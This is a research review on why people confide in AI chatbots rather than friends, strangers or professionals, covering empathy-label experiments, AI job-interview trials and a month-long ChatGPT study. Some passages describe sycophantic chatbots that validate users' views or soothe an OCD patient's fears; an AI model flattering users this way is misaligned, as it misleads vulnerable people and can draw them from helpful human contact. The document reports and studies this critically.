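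The burden is unequal because some people face disapproval wherever they turn. Stigma leads others to judge them more harshly, for reasons that may have nothing to do with what they did. Disapproval also cannot correct people who keep quiet to avoid it, like the mother who shouted at her children and never asked the Facebook group for help.

Tetlock and colleagues found a hint that being judged could both help and harm the people most sensitive to it. Socially anxious participants thought in a more complex way than others when they faced an unknown listener before taking a position, but they became more one-sided than others when they had to defend a position to a conservative. Each result comes from about 40 people, and most of the study's predictions about personality failed.

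Some critics say that defenders of friction romanticise bad behaviour. Michael's newsletter quotes an essay published under the name of an AI companion, Seven Verity, which suggests that what people defend as growth may be "just toxicity with a better publicist." The essay's examples include manipulation, the silent treatment and keeping score. The distinction between growth and toxicity is sound, because a partner who sulks for a week gives less information than one who explains what hurt. However, an AI companion's essay is not evidence about human relationships, and its human readers may have their own reasons to like the conclusion.

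If other people's reactions are useful because they challenge us, a machine might be able to provide the challenge without the cruelty. *Filter Babel* (2026) discusses AI that deliberately introduces small doses of friction for people who would otherwise be overwhelmed, and withdraws it as they grow more resilient. This might suit another of the mothers, who feared the group's comments but could perhaps bear one pointed question. *Filter Babel* expresses doubt that such AI would fully replace another person, who has a will of their own and can act on it. A chatbot can tell the woman from the birthday dinner that her story was unkind, but it cannot decide to stop inviting her.

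### Telling useful friction from harmful friction

Treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder is a fairly clear case of useful friction. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* describes a patient who fears catching HIV from a door handle. A sycophantic chatbot may go along with the fear, listing unlikely dangers in soothing language. A skilled clinician arranges for the patient to find out that the feared event does not happen. The patient is uncomfortable in the clinician's office, but the facts show who is right, and the clinician can measure whether the fear declines.

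Most personal advice has no such test, and a person's immediate reaction is a poor substitute. Someone who backs down may have seen a mistake or may just want the conversation to end. Tetlock told Beck about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone. Researchers could ask people for their opinion again in private a week later. A change that lasted would be better evidence of learning, though people can also absorb a prejudice permanently.

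Researchers need problems with checkable answers, such as forecasting questions, to tell learning from conformity. In a long-running study, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters who were accountable for how they reasoned shared their knowledge more effectively, which made observers more accurate. Forecasters who were accountable for both their reasoning and their results were more accurate than those accountable for reasoning alone.

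A similar experiment could test listeners. Participants would draw up a plan from materials that lead either to a conventional plan with a hidden mistake or to a sound plan that looks odd. They would then discuss it with an agreeable chatbot, a critical chatbot, a friend or a stranger whose views they did not know. Friction would be useful if it removed only the mistakes and harmful if it also removed the odd but sound plans. Researchers could then give everyone a second, more embarrassing problem and let them choose whether to take it to the same listener. If the people who chose not to return came mostly from groups that already face stigma, a listener who had caught many mistakes in the first round might still be a poor check.

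## The case that most people still prefer people

Sceptics doubt that machines are drawing many people away from human listeners, an assumption behind both the case for confiding in machines and the case for social friction. They think people prefer machines only for certain topics and at certain moments, and mostly use them in addition to human help. The Elon survey seems at first to support them, since most of its respondents would rather talk to friends or family than to AI.

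Public opinion leans the same way. In a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, more people said that chatbots hurt those who use them for social and mental health support than said that chatbots help (Yam 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). But this is an opinion about chatbot users in general. Someone who holds it may still use a chatbot for support, so experiments in which people have to choose are better evidence.

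### Choosing the human, rating the machine higher

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, offered people two decks of cards, labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". In the first experiment, participants read 20 short accounts of suffering, such as going to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They imagined themselves in each situation, picked a deck and read a sympathetic reply from it. Undergraduate research assistants had written the replies in the human deck, and ChatGPT-4o had written those in the AI deck. Participants then rated each reply on a seven-point scale, including how comforted it made them feel.

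The second experiment repeated this with students. The third used new situations, half of them happy, and better human replies. Trained crisis responders wrote some of these replies, and members of the public whom raters had selected as highly empathetic wrote the rest. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose who should reply to each, knowing they would later receive real replies to two of them.

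| Experiment | Participants | Choices that went to the human | Participants who mostly chose AI | AI's lead in ratings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined suffering, adults | 152 | 57.1% | 25.0% | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined suffering, students | 196 | 57.8% | 16.3% | 0.83 |
| 3. Better human replies, students | 195 | 62.1% | 11.3% | 0.18 |
| 4. Participants' own situations, adults | 148 | 58.4% | 25.7% | 0.26 |

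The first row shows ratings of overall quality, and the other rows show ratings of empathy. In all four experiments, people chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher, which Wenger and colleagues call a paradox.

The decision rule shows why this preference is puzzling. The human writer was a stranger whom participants would never meet, and the human reply took no longer to arrive than the AI's, so J and T were both close to zero. The choice should therefore have depended on H, the extra value of the human's help. Judging by the ratings, H was negative, so people should have picked the AI. Perhaps they wanted something that the main ratings missed. AI had no reliable advantage over good human replies in how connected people felt to the writer or how authentic the reply seemed. Participants also rated only the replies they had chosen, so AI's average would have been higher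 if they picked it for situations they thought it would handle well.

The AI's lead also shrank from 0.83 points to 0.18 when the human replies came from people who were good at writing them.

A split of 58 to 42 is a mild preference, and it gives little support to the idea that only certain people like machines. If every student in the second experiment had a 58 percent chance of picking the human in each round, about 17 percent would still pick AI in most rounds by luck, and 16.3 percent did. Using a statistical model, Wenger and colleagues also found almost no stable differences between those students. Differences among the adults were clearer but still small. Many participants may have been curious about both decks, which would pull the split closer to 50 percent than their real preference.

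### What an AI label does to the same words

An earlier experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated the effect of a reply's words from the effect of its label. As Wenger and colleagues describe it, participants wrote about a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from either a person or AI, with a label that might be false. The AI replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people rated replies as less empathetic when they were labeled as coming from AI.

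*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed the effect of the label in nine studies with 6,282 participants, all of whom received replies written by AI. Those who were told that a human had written the reply found it more supportive and felt better after reading it, unless they suspected that the human had used AI. According to ScienceBlog, the gap largely disappeared when the reply only recognised the person's feelings and did not express shared feeling or concern.

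The label therefore seems to matter most when the value of a reply depends on somebody having felt something. A man whose father has just died may lose most of the comfort of a reply when he learns that software wrote it, while a man asking whether his email sounds rude loses little. This fits the sceptics' claim that people accept machines for some kinds of help and not others. Neuroscience News reports that participants were also willing to wait longer for a human reply when they could have had one from AI immediately.

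People do not always prefer the reply labelled as human, however. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to compare AI and human replies to other people's experiences. They preferred the AI's replies even when they knew which were which. Rubin and colleagues had changed only the label, but here the words differed too, and the AI's were apparently good enough to outweigh the label. The raters were also onlookers who did not need comfort themselves. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, describes the same opposing effects of wording and label, and concludes that people still prefer human empathy, even when they have to wait for it.

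### A chatbot that seems more judgmental

In four online experiments, researchers showed more than 2,000 people the same mental health hotline chat with "Robin". Some believed that Robin was a human professional and others that Robin was a chatbot. People found the chatbot more judgmental, which made them less willing to use the service, tell it anything or follow its recommendations. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people like chatbots because chatbots do not judge.

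This appears to contradict Gratch and colleagues, whose participants feared judgment less when they thought they were talking to a computer. But "judgmental" can mean two things. When asked to explain, the hotline participants described a chatbot that rushed to a conclusion without understanding the problem. Someone can find a chatbot hasty and still feel less exposed talking to it, because nobody will think less of them. In the decision rule, haste raises H by making the machine's help less useful, while J may not change. The studies also differed in that Gratch and colleagues' participants had just answered questions about their own lives, while the hotline participants were looking at someone else's chat.

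The hotline experiments compared the chatbot with a professional, whose job includes listening without reproach. A comparison with the viewer's boss or mother might have given a different result.

### Preferring a person and asking the machine

Nourian, Callis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI*, surveyed 60 students and then interviewed 14, including 12 who had taken the survey. The survey results appear to strongly support the sceptics. Students preferred to get support from other people, such as advisers and more senior students. Of the 56 who had used AI to adapt to life in the United States, 86 percent had used it for academic work and the same share for practical matters such as visa forms. Only 20 percent had used it for stress, loneliness or homesickness, although 39 percent of those who described their biggest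 difficulties named such problems.

In the interviews, students gave reasons for avoiding the people they had said they preferred. One thought AI would be more patient with someone who could not follow an explanation, and was "maybe afraid" that a person would get annoyed. Another found it easier to ask a tool that "doesn't know your family, doesn't know your friends" and would not tell anybody. The same student also used ChatGPT for a reason unrelated to judgment. Her parents were asleep in another time zone, so she asked it whether some fish was still good. Others avoided AI for emotional matters, and one said he would be "creeped out" by an AI designed to become his friend.

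The survey and interview findings can both be accurate. A student who says she prefers human help means that it is worth more to her, so H is above zero. But she will ask a human only if H is also larger than J + T, and a question about preferred support doesn't measure the annoyance she expects to cause. The students who used AI for psychological problems showed a similar split. They rated its usefulness at 3.63 out of 5, lower than students did for any other kind of problem, but their intention to keep using it averaged 4.0. Nourian and colleagues attribute this to a lack of other options, though only 11 students had used AI this way.

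The interviews are also self-reports from a small group who mostly studied computing. Researchers could test this better by asking students whom they prefer to turn to, then having them record for two weeks each problem they had and whom or what they asked first.

### Stranger, friend or professional

Studies that find a preference for humans often compare AI with different kinds of people. Wenger and colleagues' participants chose between AI and a stranger. Elon's respondents compared AI with friends and family, and the hotline viewers compared it with a professional. People have little to lose from a stranger's disapproval or from going without a stranger's help. A friend's help and good opinion matter more. A professional may be the most useful of the three and the slowest to reach, and may also have the power to do something the person fears, such as forcing a hospital stay.

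Suppose a student has stopped going to lectures and is ashamed of it. A chatbot's help would be worth $20 to her. All figures here are invented and in dollars.

| Whom she could ask | Value of the human's help | H (extra value over the chatbot) | J (judgment avoided) | T (time and money saved) | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger online | 22 | 2 | 1 | 0 | The stranger |
| A close friend | 40 | 20 | 25 | 0 | The chatbot |
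| A counsellor, after a week's wait | 60 | 40 | 10 | 35 | The chatbot |

She would choose the human in an experiment like Wenger and colleagues'. If a pollster asked whether she would rather talk to friends or to AI, she would probably say friends, because their help is worth twice as much to her. Yet she would take this problem to the chatbot instead of her friend or the counsellor. If she had only overslept one lecture, J might fall to 3 and she would tell her friend.

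Even if the sceptics are right that people prefer machines for only a few topics, the preference may still do harm. Those may be the topics on which she most needs somebody to react. A survey that counts conversations would show that she tells her friend nearly everything, but it would miss the lectures.

### Chatbot users who also talk to people

Sceptics also argue that machines mostly add to human help, and one survey of young people offers some support. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 19.2 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The figure was 27.7 percent among those who had discussed their mental health with a physician in the past six months, which implies about 17 percent among the rest. So young chatbot users do not, on the whole, avoid doctors.

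A chatbot could add to human contact by giving people a place to practise. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions in which people described using chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations, and also in place of friends or therapists. The discussions don't show how often either happens.

Surveys cannot settle the question either, because distress may drive people both to chatbots and to other people. University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who used AI for health questions had 52 percent greater odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46 percent greater odds for depression. The study does not show that AI caused either one. Anxious people may have more health questions, and they may also have more to discuss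 with their friends.

An invented example shows how far this can mislead. In a group of 1,000 young adults, 400 are distressed. Without chatbots, 80 percent of the distressed and 20 percent of the others would confide in a friend. Then 60 percent of the distressed and 10 percent of the others start using chatbots, which makes each user a quarter less likely to confide in a friend.

| | Number of people | Number who confide in a friend | Share |
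|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 300 | 153 | 51% |
| Non-users | 700 | 236 | 34% |

A survey would find that chatbot users confide in friends far more often than non-users, even though chatbots had stopped 51 people from doing so. Comparing only distressed people would reveal the drop, since 60 percent of distressed users would confide in friends, against 80 percent of distressed non-users. But real surveys measure distress roughly, and people also differ in other ways, such as how readily they talk about themselves. The order of events matters too, because a friend may have suggested the chatbot, or the chatbot may have suggested talking to a friend. Trials that assign chatbot use at random avoid these problems.

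## Is it judgment that people avoid, and do they expect too much of it

In the invented example of the student who stopped going to lectures, shame alone kept her from telling her friend, but keeping her from the counsellor took both shame and a week's wait. To find out how much of the preference for machines comes from fear of judgment, researchers have to hold delay constant or at least measure it. They also have to check whether the fear is accurate, because J in the decision rule is only the student's guess about how her friend would react, and her friend might have been kind.

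### A chatbot or a stranger, with no wait for either

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, removed most of the delay. In three studies, they asked 1,951 participants from online panels to recall a significant emotional experience, good or bad, from the past month. Participants then chose whether to discuss it by text with an AI chatbot or another participant. The conversation would be anonymous, and nobody had reason to expect either partner to take longer. Even so, 75.5 percent chose the AI in the first study, 69.6 percent in the second and 63.2 percent in the third.

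Participants also used seven-point scales to rate what they expected from each partner. Those who chose AI and those who chose a human had very different expectations.

| What participants expected (points) | Participants who chose AI | Participants who chose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Extra emotional support from the human | 0.10 | 2.24 |
| Extra judgment from the human | 1.93 | −0.06 |
| Better advice from the human | −0.63 | 1.26 |
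| More confidentiality from the human | −1.04 | 0.97 |

Shi and colleagues then estimated how well each expectation predicted the choice, holding the other three constant. Emotional support was the strongest predictor, with an odds ratio of 3.25, followed by freedom from judgment (2.25), advice (1.40) and confidentiality (1.36).

A ratio of 3.25 means that the odds of choosing the human more than tripled when expected support from the human, relative to the AI, rose by one unit. The unit appears to be a standard deviation, which is a little under two points on these scales. For someone with a one-in-three chance of choosing the human, which is about average here, one more unit of expected support would raise that chance to 62 percent, and one more of expected freedom from judgment would raise it to 53 percent.

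Fear of judgment predicts the choice even when there is no wait to avoid, but the help people expect predicts it at least as well. Expected support is part of H in the decision rule. People who chose the AI thought they were giving up almost no support, so even a small fear of judgment could have been enough to make them choose it.

These are correlations, however. People who chose AI rated it higher on three of the four scales, and some of them may simply like AI and rate it well on everything. In the second and third studies, participants gave their ratings before choosing, so they were less likely to be justifying a choice they had already made. The judgment scale was also broad, covering both whether participants would worry about the impression they made and whether they could be true to themselves.

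Wenger and colleagues found the opposite preference, with about 58 percent of choices going to a human stranger. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation makes people think about being judged more than a single written reply does, which is plausible, though neither team tested it. Who "human" refers to also matters. In a fourth study by Shi and colleagues, where it could mean a friend, most participants preferred a person at first.

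### Job applicants who picked the AI interviewer

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied a choice with more at stake. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines between March and June 2025. The firm randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of the roughly 13,000 who made a choice, 78 percent picked the AI.

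Jabarian told Poets&Quants, in *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, that this number "saddens me most as a human being" and that convenience was not the whole explanation. But applicants who picked the AI still faced a human's judgment. A recruiter reviewed each interview afterwards, whether a person or the AI had conducted it, and decided whether to make an offer, and the firm told applicants so. At most, picking the AI let them avoid hearing a recruiter's reactions while they talked.

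The AI also saved time, because it could interview applicants whenever they liked, including straight after the invitation. Among people who applied remotely and went on to start a job, the median wait for an interview was about four and a half hours shorter with the AI. Of all remote applicants, 82 percent chose the AI, compared with 69 percent of those who walked into a recruitment site. The walk-in applicants had already made the trip, so they probably had less time to save.

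Convenience could explain that difference, but the two groups were also offered the choice in different ways. If remote applicants did not reply to the invitation, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked whether they preferred it or a human, which may have persuaded some to choose it. At the recruitment sites, a human recruiter asked applicants which they preferred. It can't be easy to tell a recruiter that you would rather talk to software, yet more than two-thirds of these applicants did.

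People may also choose machines because they fear bias. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists three reasons the researchers suggest, which are perceived fairness, a more standardised interview and convenience. Among applicants who could not choose their interviewer, 6.0 percent of those interviewed by a human reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.3 percent of those interviewed by the AI. Only 14 percent of those invited completed the survey, so these figures rest on few reports.

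Jabarian also told Poets&Quants that many candidates, especially women, felt less judged and less anxious with the AI. But in the paper's survey results, average ratings of stress and comfort barely differed between AI and human interviews. If applicants mainly dreaded a human interviewer's judgment, the AI should have made interviews noticeably less stressful. Applicants may have stayed stressed because they knew a recruiter would listen to the recording later.

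Applicants who chose the AI interviewer did slightly worse on the firm's tests afterward. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 for language and 47.5 out of 100 for analytical skills, compared with 3.37 and 49.8 for those who chose a human. An applicant with weak English may fear a recruiter's judgment, or may just expect software to be easier to satisfy. The tests came after the interview, so the interview could also have affected who stayed to take them. Jabarian and Henkel checked this by comparing applicants who chose a type of interviewer with applicants who were assigned that type. The pattern was similar but weaker, and after adjustments three of the four differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

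Liking AI explains only a little of the preference. Among surveyed applicants, 77 percent of those who expected AI to help them at work chose the AI interviewer, as did 65 percent of those who expected it to hurt them.

Jobseekers may be less keen on AI that helps decide who gets which job. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower among those who learned that AI would match them with employers than among those who learned that a human would. Some applicants refused even to be interviewed by AI, which ended 5 percent of the AI interviews in the Philippine experiment.

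Overall, the hiring evidence supports convenience better than fear of judgment as an explanation. Fear may still have swayed some applicants, particularly those who expected a biased recruiter, but the experiment cannot show how many.

### What the choice tells an employer

People who choose a machine to avoid being judged may be judged for that choice. In a follow-up described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi of Florida State University used data from the same experiment to model what happens when employers infer something about an applicant from the applicant's choice of interviewer.

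An invented example shows what an employer can infer from an applicant's choice between an AI and a human. Out of 1,000 applicants, half are strong and half are weak. If 74 percent of the strong and 82 percent of the weak choose the AI, then 780 people choose it, of whom 370 (47 percent) are strong. Of the 220 who choose a human, 130 (59 percent) are strong. Before seeing the choice, the employer would have given each applicant a 50 percent chance of being strong. Choosing the AI lowers that estimate by only about 3 percentage points because most applicants do it. Choosing a human is rarer and raises the estimate by about 9 points.

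In the model, if employers ignore which interviewer applicants choose, applicants gain because employers hire more of them, both strong and weak. Once employers take the choice into account, strong applicants gain and weak ones lose. Weak applicants remain worse off than under random assignment even if everyone understands what the choice reveals, because they could hide their weakness only by switching to the interviewer who suits them less.

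These results come from a model, and PSG's recruiters may not have drawn such inferences. They could not have done so with remote applicants, because they did not know whether an applicant had chosen the AI or the firm had assigned it. At the recruitment sites they did know, because they asked applicants for their choice, so a nervous applicant there had some reason to worry about what recruiters would infer from her answer.

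### Five minutes with a human listener

In their second and third studies, Shi and colleagues tested whether people's expectations were right. They randomly assigned participants to a five-minute text conversation with either a chatbot or another participant, regardless of which they had asked for. Both kinds of listener had the same instructions to be supportive. Afterwards, 944 people who had shared an experience rated their listener.

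Participants who talked to a human found the listener 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected, a large effect (d = 1.02). They found the human no more supportive than expected, and those who had asked for a human were disappointed, by 0.69 points. The human listeners were untrained and wrote about 15 words per message, while the chatbots wrote about 57.

The chatbots were also less judgmental than participants had expected, by 0.52 points (d = 0.50). Before the conversations, participants had expected a human to be 1.32 points more judgmental than AI. The difference between expected and experienced judgment was about 0.7 points larger for humans than for chatbots, which closed roughly half of that gap. Participants had overestimated how much more judged they would feel by a human, but they probably still felt somewhat more judged.

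People's experience of the AI also depended on what they had asked for. Only those who had chosen a chatbot rated its empathy clearly above a human listener's. Yet when Shi and colleagues used another AI model to score the transcripts, the chatbots scored just as high on empathy with people who had wanted a human.

Participants then said whether they would choose AI or a human next time. Of those assigned to AI, 70.1 percent chose AI, compared with 45.5 percent of those assigned to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that people tend to return to the kind of partner they just had, and they worry that easy access to AI will pull people away from one another.

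The participants' original choices suggest a more hopeful reading.

| Assigned listener | Had asked for AI at the start | Chose AI for next time | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 |

Most of the gap comes from people who became more willing to talk to a human after doing so. They had not found the human unusually supportive, so the most likely reason is that they felt less judged than they had feared. The before-and-after comparison is rough because the earlier question asked about another participant and the later one about a "human stranger". Still, five minutes with an ordinary stranger changed people's preferences much more than five minutes with a chatbot did.

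The experiment made the human listeners' task easy, because they were told to be kind and would never meet the speaker again. Nobody measured what they privately thought. Shi and colleagues also excluded conversations in which either side sent fewer than three messages. These were more common with human listeners, and a listener who barely replies can seem to be judging the speaker harshly. They report that including those conversations did not change the results much.

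### Misjudging friends and helpers

People also overestimate how harshly those they know will judge them. *Let It Go* (Kardas, Kumar and Epley, 2023) reports twelve experiments on revealing negative information. In some, participants imagined confessing something, such as credit card debt hidden from the family. In field experiments, participants wrote down a real secret they were keeping from someone close to them and then told that person. Those who confessed expected harsher judgment than the listeners reported.

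This exaggerated fear also keeps people quiet. McCombs School of Business' *The (Wrong) Reason We Keep Secrets* describes an experiment in which 56 percent of participants admitted to a lie. Among those the researchers had told to expect little harsh judgment, 92 percent did. Only the expectation differed, so this is better evidence than the correlations in Shi and colleagues' studies that fear of judgment changes behaviour.

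The field experiments probably overstate how safe it is to confess, because participants chose which secret to reveal. Someone hiding both a speeding ticket and an affair would presumably have written down the speeding ticket. Listeners may also have reported gentler judgments on the questionnaire than they showed later at home.

Asking for help involves a related fear of being refused or being a nuisance. Flynn and Lake (2008), in *If you need help, just ask*, found that people underestimated by as much as 50 percent how likely others were to agree to a direct request. Flynn and Lake attributed this to people forgetting how awkward it is to say no.

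If that is the whole explanation, Jimmy, the automotive technician who felt he would owe people a favour, would be wrong to expect a refusal but right to think he was imposing. Zhao and Epley (2022), in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, argue instead that people often agree because they want to help. In six experiments with 2,118 participants, people needing help consistently underestimated how willing and how pleased helpers would be, and overestimated the inconvenience.

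In the first of these experiments, 201 visitors to a public park imagined either asking to borrow a stranger's phone or being asked by a stranger to lend their own. The askers rated the stranger's willingness to lend it at 5.2 out of 10, while those being asked rated their own at 6.7. Later experiments used real requests, such as asking someone to take a photo. Helpers might have exaggerated their own generosity, although Zhao and Epley kept the answers anonymous to discourage this.

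People misjudge how helpers feel more consistently than they misjudge whether helpers will agree. When Zhao and Epley asked the park visitors what percentage of people would lend a phone, those who imagined asking guessed 50 percent and those who imagined being asked guessed 47 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. *Ask in Person* found that people who ask strangers for something by email even make the opposite error, overestimating how many will agree.

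All of these favours were also small. Lending a phone once takes a minute, while the junior accountant was about to ask her colleague to explain the same procedure for the third time. She may be right that his patience is running out, and these experiments provide little evidence that she is wrong.

*Why didn't you just ask?* (2010) reports four studies in which potential helpers, for their part, underestimated how much embarrassment stops people from asking. A manager who tells her staff that her door is always open may take their silence to mean that nobody is stuck. If she doesn't realise that they are embarrassed, she has no reason to reassure them.

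### When the fear is accurate

On average, people seem to expect too much judgment. But someone deciding whether to speak may have good reason to worry about an unlikely but severe reaction. Suppose an employee is thinking of telling her manager about her panic attacks. His help would be worth $150 to her, and a promotion she hopes for is worth $10,000 (these figures are invented). She believes there is a 10 percent chance that she will lose the promotion if she tells him, which makes J $1,000. If the true chance is 2 percent, she is exaggerating the risk fivefold, but J is still $200, which is more than his help is worth, so she is better off keeping quiet. An experiment that compared average expectations with average reactions would show that she was too pessimistic, but not that she should have told him.

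Stigma can produce this kind of risk. Most managers may react kindly to a history of addiction or psychosis, but one who doesn't may be enough to end a career. People from groups that face prejudice may also have learned from experience what to expect. Only a small minority of the applicants reported gender discrimination after a human interview, but a woman choosing an interviewer cannot tell in advance whether a human recruiter will discriminate against her.

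Kindness also offers limited protection against the consequences of a disclosure. A sympathetic doctor may still have to write down what a patient says, and an insurer or licensing body may read it years later. Nor does a doctor's kindness necessarily prevent a forced hospital stay, which one Elon respondent feared. Switching to a chatbot would not necessarily avoid a record, since it may also store what people type.

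Even so, people can overdo secrecy at work. Kardas and colleagues cite an experiment by John and colleagues in which participants imagined that they had smoked marijuana and were asked about drugs on a job application. Most (71 percent) selected "Choose not to answer". People playing the employer were somewhat more interested in hiring applicants who said yes than those who openly refused to answer. Real applicants, though, can often keep quiet without the employer noticing.

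### Separating judgment from convenience

So and his colleagues varied how embarrassing a problem was and how competent each adviser seemed, but not the wait. An experiment that varied all three could show what each contributes. It could use the design of *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), in which 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between pairs of hiring systems. The systems differed in who made the decision, how often the system erred, and whether applicants could opt out or appeal, among other features. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered.

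An experiment on the choice between a person and a chatbot could vary whether the person replies now or tomorrow, and whether they know who is asking. Suppose 40 percent of participants choose the chatbot when the person replies at once and doesn't know who is asking. If a day's delay alone raises that to 45 percent, and revealing the participant's name alone raises it to 65 percent, judgment matters far more than delay. Researchers would have to keep the quality of the help the same, because a person who knows who is asking may also give better advice.

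Choices in a questionnaire have no real consequences for participants, so a stronger version would use their real problems and pay them to pick the human. If waiting time and the quality of the help were the same for both options, T and H would be zero, and the smallest payment that gets someone to switch to the human would be a direct estimate of J. A recruitment firm could run a simpler test by making applicants wait equally long for the human or the AI interviewer. If nearly 78 percent still chose the AI, convenience could not be the main reason.

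Researchers could also tell half the participants, before they choose, how earlier listeners had reacted. If this led many of them to choose a human, exaggerated fear had been holding them back. Those who believed the information and still chose the chatbot, even though neither option involved a wait, might be worried about something that a listener's kindness would not prevent, such as a record or a lost promotion.

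## Does confiding in AI reduce turning to people

In experiments by Shi and colleagues, a single five-minute conversation with a chatbot barely changed whom people wanted to talk to next. But someone who confides in AI may do so every evening for months. The worry is that this habit causes displacement, meaning that people turn to each other less because they turn to machines. A woman who tells a chatbot about a quarrel has displaced nothing if she also tells her sister, or if she would otherwise have told nobody.

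### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the month, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference, and participants could tick more than one.

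Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. People could choose both, so more of them choosing AI did not have to mean fewer choosing a human.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before and after | Change (points) | Chose a human, before and after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% to 72.3% | −10.3 |
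| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% to 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% to 81.6% | −1.5 |

Every participant in the trial used ChatGPT, so the non-personal group has to serve as the comparison. Its members had the same daily task for the same month and answered the same question twice. If getting used to the software were enough to make people want to confide in it, their answers should have changed too. They hardly changed, which suggests that the shift came from what people talked about.

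The open-ended group comes closest to everyday use. On average, 9.6 percent of its members' conversations were about emotional support, compared with 43.1 percent in the personal group, yet the share choosing AI rose almost as much. A few such conversations may be enough to shift someone's preference toward AI. The evidence that this group turned away from people is weaker, because the fall in the share choosing a human was not statistically distinguishable from the fall in the non-personal group.

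However, the groups differed before the first conversation. At the start, 31.6 percent of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2 percent of the non-personal group, and chance would rarely produce such a wide gap between random groups of over 300 people. Dropout may explain the gap. The analysis included only about half of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey, partly because the researchers excluded those who skipped daily tasks. People who disliked telling ChatGPT about private matters may have been more likely to quit if they had to do it every day.

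After Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, the odds of choosing AI after the trial were still three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. But no adjustment can recover the answers of people who dropped out, and a month of confiding in ChatGPT might have put many of them off. So the trial probably overstates how much the average person would shift toward choosing AI.

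### Who receives the most validation

Shi and colleagues had an AI model count 13 behaviours in the transcripts to see which were associated with the shift. Participants whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, with an odds ratio of 1.98 per standard deviation. For someone with a one-in-three chance of choosing AI, one standard deviation more validation corresponds to a chance of about one in two. Participants who shared their problems more often were also more likely to choose AI, with a similar odds ratio of 1.91.

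The researchers did not assign anyone to receive more validation, so these are only correlations. A man who tells ChatGPT about his failing marriage gives it more feelings to validate than a man planning a holiday, and he may already have been withdrawing from his friends.

One of the 13 behaviours was providing support resources. The more often ChatGPT did this, the more likely participants were to choose AI and the less likely they were to choose a human. This is probably because the participants with the worst troubles received most of the resources and also came to rely most on ChatGPT, not because pointing people towards help drives them away from other people. The same could be true of validation.

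### Loneliness and dependence in the same trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same 981 people's answers about loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. It found no significant differences between the assigned topics, or between text and voice. Four of the 11 authors worked at OpenAI and the rest at the MIT Media Lab.

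A month of personal conversations made people more willing to confide in AI, but it did not leave them measurably lonelier or less sociable than a month of impersonal ones. Perhaps a change in preference takes longer than a month to affect whom people see, or perhaps people who say they would choose AI don't change their behavior much.

Participants who chose to use ChatGPT for longer than the task required did worse on these measures, whatever their assigned topic. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also tended to depend on it more. A lonely person has more reason to keep talking, so the extra use may not have caused the worse results. Researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random to learn whether heavy use causes loneliness.

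### A chatbot that takes the user's side

The trial with OpenAI used ordinary ChatGPT, so it could not separate the effect of confiding in a machine from the effect of its agreeableness. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied the agreeableness by giving the same model, GPT-4o, different instructions. The sycophantic version supported the user's views. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side, and a second step removed any remaining validating language.

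In the first study, 228 people said how much they would value different kinds of support from someone close to them or from AI. They valued understanding and care (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) much more from someone close, but had no clear preference about who provided practical information. In a second study, 391 people discussed a real situation with one of the two chatbots. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated it higher on care (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), the kinds of support that people in the first study preferred to get from someone close, but not on information.

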